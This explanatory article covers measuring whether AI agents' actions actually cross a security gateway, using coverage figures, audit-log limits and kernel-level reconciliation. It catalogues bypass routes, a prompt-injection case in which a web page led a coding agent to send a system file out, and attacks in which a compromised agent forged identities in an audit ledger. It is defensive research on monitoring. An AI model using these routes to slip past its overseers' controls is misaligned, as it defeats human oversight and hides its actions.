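# Verifying from outside that AI agents' actions pass through a security control

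## Agents, gateways and what coverage means

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. Many companies place a security control between their agents and the internal data and services the agents use. The control is a program that checks each action against a written policy and allows or refuses it. If an agent's request reaches a service by another route, it succeeds without the control examining or logging it. Outside verification means using evidence the control did not produce to estimate what share of the agents' actions passed through it.

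### One request, from choice to effect

Suppose a customer-support agent needs the record of customer 4471. The agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the program that runs the model in a loop and executes the actions it chooses. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as harness. The model produces only text. Its input includes the user's question and a list of tools, and in this case it outputs a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. The tool here is `get_customer`, and the argument is the customer number, `4471`. Nothing happens outside the model until the harness extracts the call from the output and executes it. The harness then appends the result to the text that the model reads next.

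The tool in this case sits on a tool server, which the harness calls through the *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a common protocol for such calls that Anthropic released in November 2024. A tool server may be a remote service that answers over HTTP or a local process that the harness starts on the same machine. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that such a local server runs with the permissions of the user's account.

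For the customer record, the harness writes an HTTP request. The body contains the method (`tools/call`), the tool's name, the arguments and a number that lets the harness match the response to the request. In the 28 July 2026 version of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the headers repeat the method and the tool's name, so equipment along the way can sort requests without opening the body. Servers reject a request if its headers and body don't match.

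The organisation has configured the harness to send this request to a *gateway*, which passes it on to the tool server. A gateway is an enforcement point on the network between agents and the tools or models they call. An *enforcement point* is any place where a control examines an action and allows or refuses it. Gateways also have uses besides security. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that without a gateway, every agent has to keep track of server addresses, manage separate credentials and adapt to each change that a server's owner makes to its tools.

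When the request for customer 4471 arrives, the gateway identifies the sender, checks whether the policy allows a support agent to call `get_customer` and to use these arguments, logs the decision and forwards the request. The server validates the arguments and runs the tool's function, which queries the database. The record then goes back to the harness, which adds it to the model's input.

An organisation can put the enforcement point in the client, on the network or at the server, and each place has its own weakness. Gerstenhaber and Johnson's *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* follows a similar call through all three. A check in the client can examine the call's full arguments and covers local tool servers, but the security team must reproduce it in every client that employees use. A network gateway serves many clients but misses calls to local servers, which produce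 no network traffic. A check at the server runs last and still applies when users switch clients, but it protects only that server.

The same agent can also fetch the same record without the gateway. The gateway is an address in the harness's configuration, and the customer service will answer any caller with a valid credential unless somebody has configured it to refuse. The harness may have the tool server's own address and connect to it directly. It may start a local tool server that has its own credential and queries the service directly. Or the model may use a different tool, such as a command shell, to contact the service's ordinary programming interface. In each case the agent obtains record 4471 and the gateway handles no request for it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) counts 15 routes by which a harness can turn a model's decision into an effect. The gateway can be bypassed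 without an attack. Connecting an agent to a tool server can take a single line of configuration, as Gerstenhaber and Johnson note, and an employee may add that line without checking whether the server is approved.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The demand that a security control examine everything is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them might write programs to defeat the computer's security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for analysts to examine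 and test completely. It must be small because, Anderson argued, there is no basis for certifying the system as secure unless someone can ascertain that the mechanism works correctly and runs every time.

Anderson's worked example was the HIS 635, a mainframe of the day whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor is counted as part of the mechanism, the mechanism becomes far too large to analyze completely, because the supervisor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

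*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) named the second of these requirements, constant invocation, *complete mediation*, the term still used today: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper applies this rule to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and concludes that a system needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. Both points apply to agents. A deployment that lets agents call tool servers directly while the gateway restarts does not have complete mediation, however short the restart. If six agents share one credential, the gateway has no foolproof way of identifying which of them sent a request.

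A gateway must also be invoked every time, and installing it does not ensure that. On the HIS 635, the hardware at least forced a user program's memory references through the check, whereas requests reach a gateway because somebody configured a harness to send them there. Some recent designs for agent controls are explicit about this. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate for agent frameworks and treats complete mediation as an assumption that the people who deploy the gate must satisfy. Placing the gate at the framework's single point for running tools satisfies it weakly. Scanning the source code for direct calls helps somewhat, but misses calls that the software assembles while running. The strongest option is a kernel or network arrangement that lets tool processes reach only the gate.

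*CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a system of signed permits for agent actions and reports a test in which a direct alternate path was left open. The protected effect still took place, although every permit mechanism on the normal path worked correctly. A gateway can therefore be bypassed even when it has no faults.

Even a designer who controls the whole operating system can overestimate how many of an agent's actions pass through a gateway. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) built a gateway into the kernel of a purpose-made operating system and at first claimed that 123 paths from agent to system were "100% mediated". The July 2026 revision replaced that claim. Son's rebuilt test listed 59 paths, including six system calls that reached resources without passing through a gate.

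### Coverage as a fraction

*Coverage* is the share of in-scope actions that cross the enforcement point:

coverage = in-scope actions that crossed the enforcement point ÷ all in-scope actions

The same fraction works for agents or other units, so a coverage figure means little without its unit and scope. With Son's numbers, the percentage depends heavily on the denominator. Six ungated paths are about 10% of all 59, but many of the 59 don't need a gate, and the same six are 43% of the 14 system calls that reach a governed resource. Neither percentage measures how often agents use those six calls.

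An invented example shows the effect of the unit. An organisation runs agents A and B on a workstation and agents C, D and E on a server. The scope is the 1,000 requests they make to the customer database in one day. Of these, 990 are single-record lookups, which all five agents make through the gateway and which move 100 megabytes in total. The other ten are bulk exports that agent E makes straight from the database, and they move 900 megabytes in total.

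| Unit | When the unit counts as covered | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Every request from the agent crossed the gateway | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Machines | Every request from every agent on the machine crossed | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Actions | The request crossed | 990 of 1,000 | 99% |
| Bytes | The request that moved them crossed | 100 of 1,000 MB | 10% |

The engineer who reports 99% here and the auditor who reports 10% agree on the facts but count different things. The share of actions measures how often the policy had a chance to apply. The share of bytes is more relevant to someone worried about stolen data, while agents and machines are natural units for tracking a rollout. The result also depends on the counting rule. If one request through the gateway is enough to make an agent "covered", coverage by agent rises to 100%, because E made some of its lookups through the gateway.

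Scope can change the figure just as much. Suppose a script written by an employee, with a model in its loop, sent 500 further requests to the same database that day, all bypassing the gateway. Coverage by action is then 990 of 1,500, or 66%. If nobody in the organisation knows about the script, it will still report 99%.

### Two gaps

The script and agent E's exports both lower coverage, but an investigator finds them in different ways. The script is an *unlisted agent*, an agent that the organisation has not approved or recorded, often called shadow AI. Tool servers can be unlisted too. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurement of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The vendor also found servers on developers' machines that were missing from the central inventory. Inventories of installed products do not help much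 with scripts, since a script of a few dozen lines has no installer. The investigator has to compare what is running on the machines and the network with the approved list.

Agent E and the database are both on the approved list, so an inventory check would pass them. The problem is the route between them. To find it, an investigator needs to compare a record of the requests the database received with the gateway's record of the requests it forwarded. Ten exports would appear in the database's record but not in the gateway's.

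Gerstenhaber and Johnson draw this distinction for Cloudflare's own products, which can recognise MCP requests in decrypted network traffic. They call a connection to an unapproved server "shadow MCP" and a direct connection to an approved server "portal bypass", a portal being Cloudflare's form of MCP gateway. The two gaps differ in both evidence and remedy. The main control against unapproved servers is a policy on the network that the organisation manages. Preventing direct connections to approved servers also requires those servers to reject any request that did not come through the portal. Both gaps can occur together, as when the unlisted script queries the approved database, and closing one will not necessarily close the other. If the database refused direct requests, the script's 500 queries would stop, but the script would remain unlisted and could keep running and calling other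 services.

### Checked, bypassed and prevented

To count actions, an investigator has to sort them by outcome, and Toyoda and colleagues use three main categories. An action is *checked* if it crossed an enforcement point, whether the control allowed or refused it. It is *bypassed* if it took effect without crossing one. It is *prevented* if something other than the policy blocked it, such as a network filter that drops all outgoing connections except those to the gateway. A lookup refused at the gateway counts as checked. If a filter had dropped agent E's ten exports, they would count as prevented.

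A single coverage percentage is ambiguous when some actions are prevented. With the filter in place, the day's tally is 990 actions checked, none bypassed and ten prevented. Coverage is 99% if the denominator includes the ten prevented actions and 100% if it leaves them out, although no data escaped the policy. The three counts are more informative than either percentage, and they show that the ten exports failed because of the filter. A later change to the filter could therefore turn them into bypasses, even if the gateway and its policy stayed the same.

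Toyoda and colleagues acknowledge that a checked action may still be wrongly allowed because the policy is badly configured. Gateways also differ in how well they protect an agent under attack. Zheng and colleagues compared seven widely deployed MCP gateways, some of which give the model the full list of tools while others let it search for the tools it needs. With the stronger of two models, both designs did about equally well on ordinary tasks, but indirect attacks succeeded substantially less often behind the gateways with search. Nearly all of the difference came from attacks that reach the agent through injected tools. Two organisations that each route every tool call through a gateway could therefore still face quite different risks.

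A call can cross an enforcement point, and so count as checked under the definition above, without the policy being applied to it. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested a governance system he built, in which four kinds of enforcement point consult one decision service. The policy capped a search tool at 100 results, and Shaw sent a call that requested 10<sup>30</sup>. A wrapper in the agent's code, an MCP gateway and a web proxy each forwarded the call to the decision service, which denied it and recorded the denial. The fourth, a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call, could not serialise the number, so it never consulted the service. Depending on a setting, the hook either refused the call without a decision record or did not stop it and only added one to a counter of missing evidence.

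## Why a gateway's own records cannot show what it missed

Shaw's hook could at least count a call that it failed to check, but a request that bypasses the gateway leaves no record there. An organisation therefore cannot calculate the gateway's coverage from its log alone, however detailed the log is.

### Two deployments with the same log

Let *A* be the set of all in-scope actions in some period, and let *M* be the part of *A* that reaches the gateway. Coverage by action is |*M*| ÷ |*A*|, where the bars stand for the number of actions in a set. The argument has three steps:

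1. The gateway writes its log from the requests it receives, so the log depends only on *M*.
2. Two deployments can have the same *M* but a different *A*. Their gateways then write identical logs.
3. Any calculation that uses only the log must give both deployments the same answer. Their coverage differs, so the answer is wrong for at least one of them.

Suppose a gateway logs 10,000 requests to a customer database in one day. If the agents made no other requests to the database, coverage was 100%. If they also made 10,000 requests directly, coverage was 50%, and if they made 90,000 directly, it was 10%. The log is identical in all three cases. Coverage is 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + *b*), where *b* is the number of requests that bypassed the gateway, and nothing in the log limits *b*. A dashboard that takes both the numerator and the denominator from the log will display 100% every time.

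Recording more fields per line does not help, because the extra fields only describe *M* more fully. An engineer who knows that these agents usually make about 20,000 requests a day might suspect the 50% figure, but that knowledge comes from outside the log.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same data. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove non-identifiability for a related problem, matching each logged action to one of a user's delegated tasks. In one of their examples, an agent performs five actions in a document editor and a chat tool within a short time. Grouping the actions by time gives one task, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace identifier gives five, and all three groupings fit the log. They propose a gateway that labels each action with its task as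 it happens, but a gateway cannot label a request it never receives.

The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no claims, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a checking rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. If two possible histories leave the same records, and the claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undecidable". A sound rule that reads only the audited party's own records can therefore never return "supported", because the same records would fit a history with one more violation that the party left out.

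Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before an agent sends it. The mail gateway's log contains a delivery to a press address on 6 March, but the complete log of the authorization server, which issues the approvals, has no approval for that email. That one email refutes the claim that every such email in March was approved, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs records that would have revealed any unapproved email.

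If the database's records contain even one in-scope query that is missing from a complete gateway log, as with agent E's exports, the claim that every request crosses the gateway is false. The gateway log alone cannot establish that there are no such queries, however many lines it has.

### A log without anomalies

A security team that reviews the log every day and finds nothing unusual learns only that the requests that reached the gateway look normal. To conclude anything about other requests, the team must assume that a bypass would change the traffic at the gateway. If an agent moves half its work to a direct connection, the number of log lines may fall noticeably, though it may also fall because of a public holiday. But an agent that has used a direct connection since its first day causes no fall.

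The 2017 breach of Equifax, a US consumer reporting agency, shows that a lack of alarms can mislead for a long time. Attackers took personal data on at least 145.5 million people in the United States. The stolen data passed through a device that Equifax had installed to inspect network traffic for malicious activity. *Data Protection* (2018), a US Government Accountability Office report based on Equifax's documents and interviews with its officials, traces the failure to an expired digital certificate. Without a valid certificate, the device could not inspect encrypted traffic and let it through.

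The attackers entered through a known vulnerability in an online portal for consumer disputes and began extracting data on 13 May 2017. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them reach 48 databases beyond the three that served the portal. They ran about 9,000 queries and sent the results out in small pieces over ordinary encrypted web connections. The attack lasted about 76 days.

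Equifax officials told GAO that the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, so encrypted traffic went uninspected for roughly a year. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* puts the period at 19 months. It adds that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, 79 of them for monitoring business-critical domains. By either account, the device inspected no encrypted traffic during the attack.

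A network administrator found the fault on 29 July during routine checks of equipment status and configuration, not through the device's own output. After replacing the certificate, which allowed inspection to resume, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion, including system commands that were not part of normal operations. Equifax took the portal offline the next day. Its investigators then reconstructed the attackers' steps from the affected systems' logs, which the attackers had not erased.

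Equifax's traffic did cross the device, so routing was not the problem. In the proof, *M* must therefore mean the actions that the gateway examines. Requests that it forwards unread belong with those that bypass it, because its log is equally uninformative about both.

A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog about GAO's findings asks whether an organisation would notice if one of its many intrusion detection systems went silent for a week, or if one set of rules stopped firing. An alert that fires when a log stops growing can catch complete silence fairly easily, but partial silence is harder to detect. Equifax's device could still inspect unencrypted traffic, and a gateway that handles only half of an organisation's requests still produces a log that grows every day.

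### Numbered requests

Another reply is that agents could number their requests. If the gateway logs requests 499 and 501 from an agent but not 500, a request is missing. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture for investigating harm by groups of agents that uses this idea. It places recorders, which the agents cannot influence, at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries separately for each channel. If a corrupt logging component drops an entry, the gap triggers an alarm when the next entry arrives.

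Unbroken numbering establishes that no numbered request has disappeared from the middle of the sequence. The newest entries are less certain, because a missing entry leaves a gap only once a later one arrives. Relying on the numbering also assumes that every action receives a number. If an agent runs a shell command that contacts the database directly, the command may bypass the counter and leave the gateway's sequence unbroken. Sardianos and colleagues accept this limit and say their guarantee covers only the channels that pass through a recorder. They require the organisation to publish a list of those channels, and of any known channels without a recorder, before the system starts, but the list cannot include channels that nobody knows about.

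A counter in the harness that numbered every action, whatever its route, would do better. If the harness made 20 calls and sent calls 7 and 12 directly to the database, the numbers in the gateway's log would jump from 6 to 8 and from 11 to 13. The first step of the proof would no longer hold, because the numbers would carry information about *A* into the log. But that information would be only as reliable as the harness, and it would cover only the agents that use the counter, so it would miss an employee's script with its own loop.

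A counter that covers only some routes can also cause errors in a system that relies on it. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, built a prototype in which agents change the settings of network routers through controlled interfaces. Each successful change raises a network-wide counter, and the prototype rejects observations collected at an earlier count because it treats them as stale. It does not detect changes that bypass the interfaces. Such a change would not raise the counter, so the prototype could accept an outdated observation as current.

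### Signed and chained logs

Vendors often present signed logs as audit trails. In a typical design, each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the hash before it:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *e*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th entry, *h*<sub>i</sub> is its hash, SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone alters an old entry, every later hash stops matching. A digital signature also lets an outsider confirm who issued the entries. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades log integrity on a four-level scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed.

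All of these measures protect only the entries that exist. A log can reach the highest level on the scale and still contain only half of the agents' actions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident audit trail with hashes stored on a blockchain, lists completeness as an "explicit non-goal". Zhao extends the earlier argument to prove that these checks can miss omitted actions. An omitted action changes neither the signed entries nor an outside party's copy of the latest hash, so both still verify.

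In the email example, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway's log lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, its log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao treats that email as undecidable until another record identifies the sender. The gateway's log can serve as the independent record here because the claim is about the agent's emails, and every external email must pass through the gateway. It could not settle a claim that no email avoids the gateway, because the completeness of that same log would be in question.

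Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, whereas a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

A chain can even lose decisions that the control did make. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied a service that writes each decision to a hash-chained database before it answers the agent's software. Shaw gave every request a unique identifier, recorded the answers separately on the client's side, and compared the two records after injecting 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full storage. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, the chain contained every decision that a client had received. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed writes before saving them to disk. In five runs with this setting, crashes erased seven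 decisions that clients had already received, at least one per run. Every chain still passed verification because the missing entries were the newest and the links between the others were intact, so the loss could be detected only from the client's record.

Shaw's tests also produced the opposite error. The chain contained 287 decisions on requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 that reached the client after its two-second deadline. A client that refuses a call if no decision arrives in time would not have run those calls. Counting log lines can therefore overstate how many actions took effect, so the numerator of the coverage fraction also needs checking.

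An executed action may also fail to produce the intended result. Zhang and colleagues replayed 45 sequences of router commands from agents' runs. Of these, 32 produced the required network state and 13 did not. A checker that used only the records of the commands could not confirm any of the 32 successes.

### When the network permits no other route

The most convincing reply is *forced routing*, a network or operating-system arrangement that leaves an agent no route except through the gateway. Every in-scope action that takes effect must then cross the gateway, and *A* equals *M* if *A* leaves out prevented actions. The second deployment in the proof, with its 10,000 direct requests, cannot exist under this arrangement. If the log has no line for a database, no agent in scope used it.

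Mishra and Sharad describe this as the difference between mandatory and best-effort routing. A proxy placed beside the agent can make routing mandatory if a network policy blocks everything else. A wrapper in the agent's own code is easier to install, but it usually gives only best-effort coverage because it depends on how the agent is built. If routing is mandatory, the absence of gateway records is evidence that no action took place within the declared scope. Investigators relying on best-effort routing can reconstruct activity on the covered routes but have to treat the others as unknown.

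When an agent's requests are forced through a gateway, the absence of a request from the gateway's log is evidence that the request never reached its target. But an auditor cannot tell from the log whether routing is forced. Suppose an engineer removes the network filter at noon, and an agent starts making extra requests directly to the database while its usual requests continue through the gateway. The afternoon's log is identical to the one the gateway would have written with the filter in place. Evidence that routing is forced must therefore come from the network or operating system, where an auditor can examine the rules and test whether they work.

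Such evidence also covers only certain machines and actions, and only for a limited period. A filter on a server does not restrict employees' laptops. A network filter does not stop a local tool server from deleting a file on its own machine. A filter that an auditor examined in March may have changed by April.

Comparing a gateway's records with a list of the tools that agents should be using can reveal some evasion of best-effort routing, but not all of it. Mishra and Sharad argue that evasion is "possible but not silent" because an investigator can make this comparison. If a listed tool produces no records while an agent is working, the agent may have stopped using the gateway for that tool altogether. But if the agent reads 100 documents through the gateway and one directly, the tool still produces records. The comparison also misses tools that aren't on the list. Mishra and Sharad's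 own summary of what the system can detect is more cautious and gives "no direct signal" for gateway bypass.

Their experiments show how easily a good score can leave out bypasses. In a simulation, they chose the gateway's coverage, 0.8, rather than measuring it. Their method then assigned every covered action to the right task, a perfect score that follows from its design. They recorded the correct assignments at the gateway, so the score doesn't cover actions that bypassed it.

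### Seen, recorded truthfully and decided correctly

Proof of forced routing would show that the control had the chance to examine an action, but not that the log describes the action accurately or that the decision was right. Each of these three claims needs separate evidence, and a system can do well on one and fail another.

In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) tested Connexin, a system they had built for clinical research, in which several agents work on a study together. A worker agent and a reviewer agent run in separate containers on separate networks. A relay connects the networks, checks each message against a routing policy and writes an audit ledger. The system had already passed its own verification tests. In the new experiment, assuming that an attacker controlled the worker, the researchers ran each scripted attack 100 times from inside the worker's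 container.

The relay did well on routing. The worker made 200 attempts to connect directly to other components and 300 to send messages that the policy prohibited, and all 500 failed. The ledger did much worse:

| Attack by the worker | Succeeded | What the ledger contained |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message under the reviewer's name | 100 of 100 | An entry naming the reviewer as sender |
| Mark another component's messages as handled | 100 of 100 | An ordinary acknowledgement, with no record of who made it |
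| Read another component's mailbox | 100 of 100 | No entry |

An investigator who relied on this ledger would have blamed the reviewer for the worker's messages. Alzahrani and Alaskar suggest that such a log is arguably worse than none, because it leads people to confident but wrong conclusions. The forged messages also undermined the relay's decisions, because it took the sender's name from the message itself and so checked the worker's messages against the reviewer's permissions. Counting log lines would also have missed the mailbox reads, since the relay handled all 100 of them and recorded none.

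The result on routing is limited to messages between agents, because the relay did not control traffic to the outside world. In the original system, the worker could open a connection to the internet, and did so in 100 of 100 attempts. Alzahrani and Alaskar count this as a failure to protect data rather than a failure of containment, so it does not affect their score of 500 blocked attempts. A measure of coverage for all outgoing actions would count it as a way around the relay.

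The researchers then built a stronger relay that gave each agent its own credential, identified senders by credential instead of by the name in the message, and restricted each mailbox to its owner. The changes took about 80 lines of code and added roughly 0.23 milliseconds to each message. All 1,200 attacks failed, and the ledger recorded the forged messages under the worker's identity. Because the attacks were scripted and no language model took part, the experiment measures what a compromised agent could do but not how often one would try.

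The credentials corrected the ledger but could not have stopped the worker from reaching the internet, because those connections did not pass through the relay. Alzahrani and Alaskar blocked such connections by changing the network settings so that the containers had no path to the outside.

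## Checking a control against the kernel's record

The ledger in Alzahrani and Alaskar's experiment had no entries for the worker's connections to the internet, but the operating system handled all of them. A program can start another program, open a file or connect to another machine only by making a *system call*, which is a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Recording these calls produces a list of effects that does not depend on the control. *Reconciliation* means matching such a list with the control's decision records. An effect without a matching decision is a possible bypass.

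### What the kernel record contains

Suppose an agent fetches customer record 4471 through a local tool server, bypassing the gateway. The harness starts the server with the system call `execve`, and the server opens its credential file with `openat` and connects to the customer service with `connect`. A sensor in the kernel can record each call's time, the process that made it and its main arguments: the program's path, the file's name, and the destination address and port. The kernel's record therefore includes the connection, which is missing from the gateway's log.

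Recent sensors for agents use *eBPF* (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel's source code. When an administrator loads such a program, the kernel's verifier first checks that it will finish and will access memory safely. The program then runs whenever execution reaches its *hook*, a chosen point in the kernel. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes three families of hook. Security-module hooks run before a sensitive operation completes and can refuse it. Tracepoints are fixed points that report an event after it has happened. Kprobes can attach to almost any kernel routine and also only observe. A sensor only needs to observe, but a control that has to refuse actions in advance needs security-module hooks.

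An attempt that the kernel records may have failed. A connection that a network filter drops starts with the same system call as one that transfers 900 megabytes, but the first counts as prevented and the second as bypassing the control. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which tracks the processes and files that agents touch, therefore places hooks where the kernel returns from an operation. It updates its state only after the operation succeeds, for example when a write moves at least one byte.

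*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) describes kernel-level records as fundamentally harder to evade or manipulate than the logs of ordinary programs. That advantage depends on the agent's permissions. Cui and colleagues assume that a compromised agent has not gained kernel-level privileges, but this may not hold on a laptop where the agent runs with administrator rights and could switch the sensor off.

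### What the record leaves out

If the kernel record includes agent E's ten bulk exports, it lists them as connections from a process to the database's address. There may be ten connections or only one, since a single connection can carry many queries. The record does not include the queries themselves. Toyoda and colleagues point out that their sensor's records carry no content, so an investigator has to infer an operation's purpose from paths, addresses and the history of the process.

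*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of the content by attaching further probes to the encryption library that the harness uses. These probes capture prompts as plain text just before encryption and responses just after decryption. They must be attached to the right library functions, so a harness with a different library needs different probes.

System calls do not carry the name of a tool either. A call to `get_customer` and a shell command that fetches the same record can produce very similar entries. AgentSight connects kernel events to a model's output with three signals:

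- The process tree links a program to the harness that started it, directly or through other programs.
- Timing links an action to a model response shortly before it, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Argument matching looks for the same file name, address or command in both the response and the system call.

In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37 that covered the attack from the first page request to the final transfer. AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average in the three workloads that Zheng, Yu and colleagues timed.

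The investigator must also decide which processes belong to the agent. Process numbers are unreliable because the kernel reuses them, and a sensor that fails to clear an old entry may attribute another program's actions to the agent. The investigator may also miss actions that the agent delays. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compromised agent that writes a script and schedules it to run an hour later. Because the system's scheduler starts the script, it runs outside the agent's process tree and long after AgentSight's timing window has closed.

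AgentLoupe addresses this by labelling files and network sockets as well as processes. When the agent writes a file, AgentLoupe labels the file with the model exchange that led to the write, and any process that later opens or runs the file inherits the label. In the scheduled-script case, this traced the script's network connection to the exchange that had produced the script. AgentLoupe increased the running time of three tasks by between 4.5% and 8%. Agent-Warden also follows marked files from one process to another, and it deliberately errs towards recording too many links rather than too few.

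Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often their labels spread too far or get lost. Either error would distort a coverage figure, because labels that spread too far add other programs' actions to the denominator, and lost labels can remove real bypasses from it.

### Fifteen routes and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to reconcile a control's decisions with kernel events one action at a time. From their list of 15 routes, they derive which ones a control can check from each of eight placements:

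| Placement | Where the control sits | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No control | Nothing |
| T1 | Gateway for HTTP tool servers | Contents and headers of the requests it forwards |
| T2 | T1, plus forced routing that blocks direct connections | As T1 |
| T3 | T2, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | As T1 |
| T4 | The harness's own permission checks | Tool name, arguments and session |
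| T5 | T4 plus a gateway for HTTP tool servers | As T4 and T1 together |
| T6 | Policy engine inside the harness process | Argument values |
| T7 | Kernel | Paths, addresses and process history |

The next table gives the derived outcomes, where a dash means "bypassed". The table omits T0 because every route bypasses it. T4, T5 and T6 share a column because they have the same outcomes.

| Family | Route | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4–T6 | T7 |
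|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-process | P1: tool in the harness, effect only in memory | – | – | – | checked | – |
| In-process | P2: tool in the harness uses files or sockets directly | – | – | – | – | checked |
| Spawned process | P3: program that ends within the tool call | – | – | – | checked | checked |
| Spawned process | P12: program that keeps running after the call | – | – | – | – | checked |
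| Network egress | P4: direct connection, not to a tool server | – | prevented | prevented | – | checked |
| Network egress | P5: request to a helper on the same machine | – | – | – | – | checked |
| Remote tool server | P6: tool call over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Local tool server | P7: tool call over pipes | – | – | checked | checked | checked |
| Local tool server | P8: tool call over another local channel | – | – | checked | checked | checked |
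| Nested call | P9: tool that itself calls a tool server | depends | depends | depends | – | checked |
| Delegation | P10: work passed to another agent | depends | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Deferred execution | P11: job handed to a scheduler or service | – | – | – | – | depends |
| Outside tool dispatch | P13: harness acts on model output without a tool call | – | depends | depends | – | checked |
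| Outside tool dispatch | P14: protocol operation other than a tool call | depends | depends | depends | – | checked |
| Outside tool dispatch | P15: request from a tool server to the harness | – | – | – | – | checked |

The uncertain entries depend on how an organisation has configured its deployment. For example, a gateway checks a nested call only if the outer tool routes the inner call through the gateway. The kernel placement catches a scheduled job only if the job reaches one of the control's hooks when it runs.

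An ordinary HTTP gateway is certain to check only one route, the HTTP tool call. Most of the gateway products that Toyoda and colleagues classified are of this kind and have nothing to block direct connections. The harness's permission checks cover five routes, and a control placed in the kernel covers 13. The kernel control is certain to miss only one route, a tool whose effect stays in memory, which the in-harness controls do check.

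Five routes (P2, P5, P11, P12 and P15) bypass every placement below T7. A company that combines a gateway with permission checks and an in-process policy engine still checks none of these routes. For calls that one of the controls already checks, the combination adds detail, such as the session from the harness and the full request from the gateway.

Toyoda and colleagues go further and write that composition adds no coverage, which is a broader claim than their own table supports. Adding T2's network filter to T4 would prevent direct connections that T4 alone would miss. A gateway may also check nested calls that the harness does not. The table marks nested calls as "depends" under T1 but as bypassed under T5, even though T5 includes a gateway, and these entries are hard to reconcile.

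A control in the kernel covers the most routes but has the least information about each action. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects write for coding agents. Only 607, about 45%, concerned events that a kernel control could match, such as running the tests before committing code. Another 38% could be checked only with the contents of files, and 17% were about matters such as reasoning or style. A company that moved its control into the kernel could therefore check more of its agents' actions, but against fewer of its rules.

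The list of fifteen routes may be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues compiled it by studying real harnesses and by comparing proposals with two AI models until all of them agreed, but their agreement does not rule out a route that they all missed.

### How guardscope measures a control

Before a run, guardscope predicts the result from the control's source code. For each route, the analysis asks what the control would have to intercept and whether any code does so, and gives the verdict "checkable", "not checkable", "conditional" or "uncertain" with the relevant files as evidence. The measurement then takes five steps:

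1. *Set-up.* A program called the runner starts the harness, the control and the sensor in fixed versions, so that another team can repeat the run. The sensor is Tracee, an eBPF tool that neither the harness nor the control can modify.
2. *Readiness test.* The runner sends an action that the loaded policy must refuse. It continues only if the control refuses the action and a record of the refusal appears in the log. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would produce false bypasses.
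3. *Workload.* The runner opens a measurement window and makes the harness carry out 15 fixed actions. It replays them without a language model, so every run attempts the same ones. Seven are tool calls, over HTTP or to local servers. The other eight are direct connections, process starts, file writes and accesses to credentials.
4. *Correlation identifiers.* Each tool call carries an identifier in its headers or metadata, which the control copies into its decision record. The control's configuration doesn't contain the identifiers, so an invented one is detectable.
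5. *Reconciliation.* The runner closes the window and collects all the records. A program called the reconciler then compares the decisions with Tracee's events and assigns each action an outcome.

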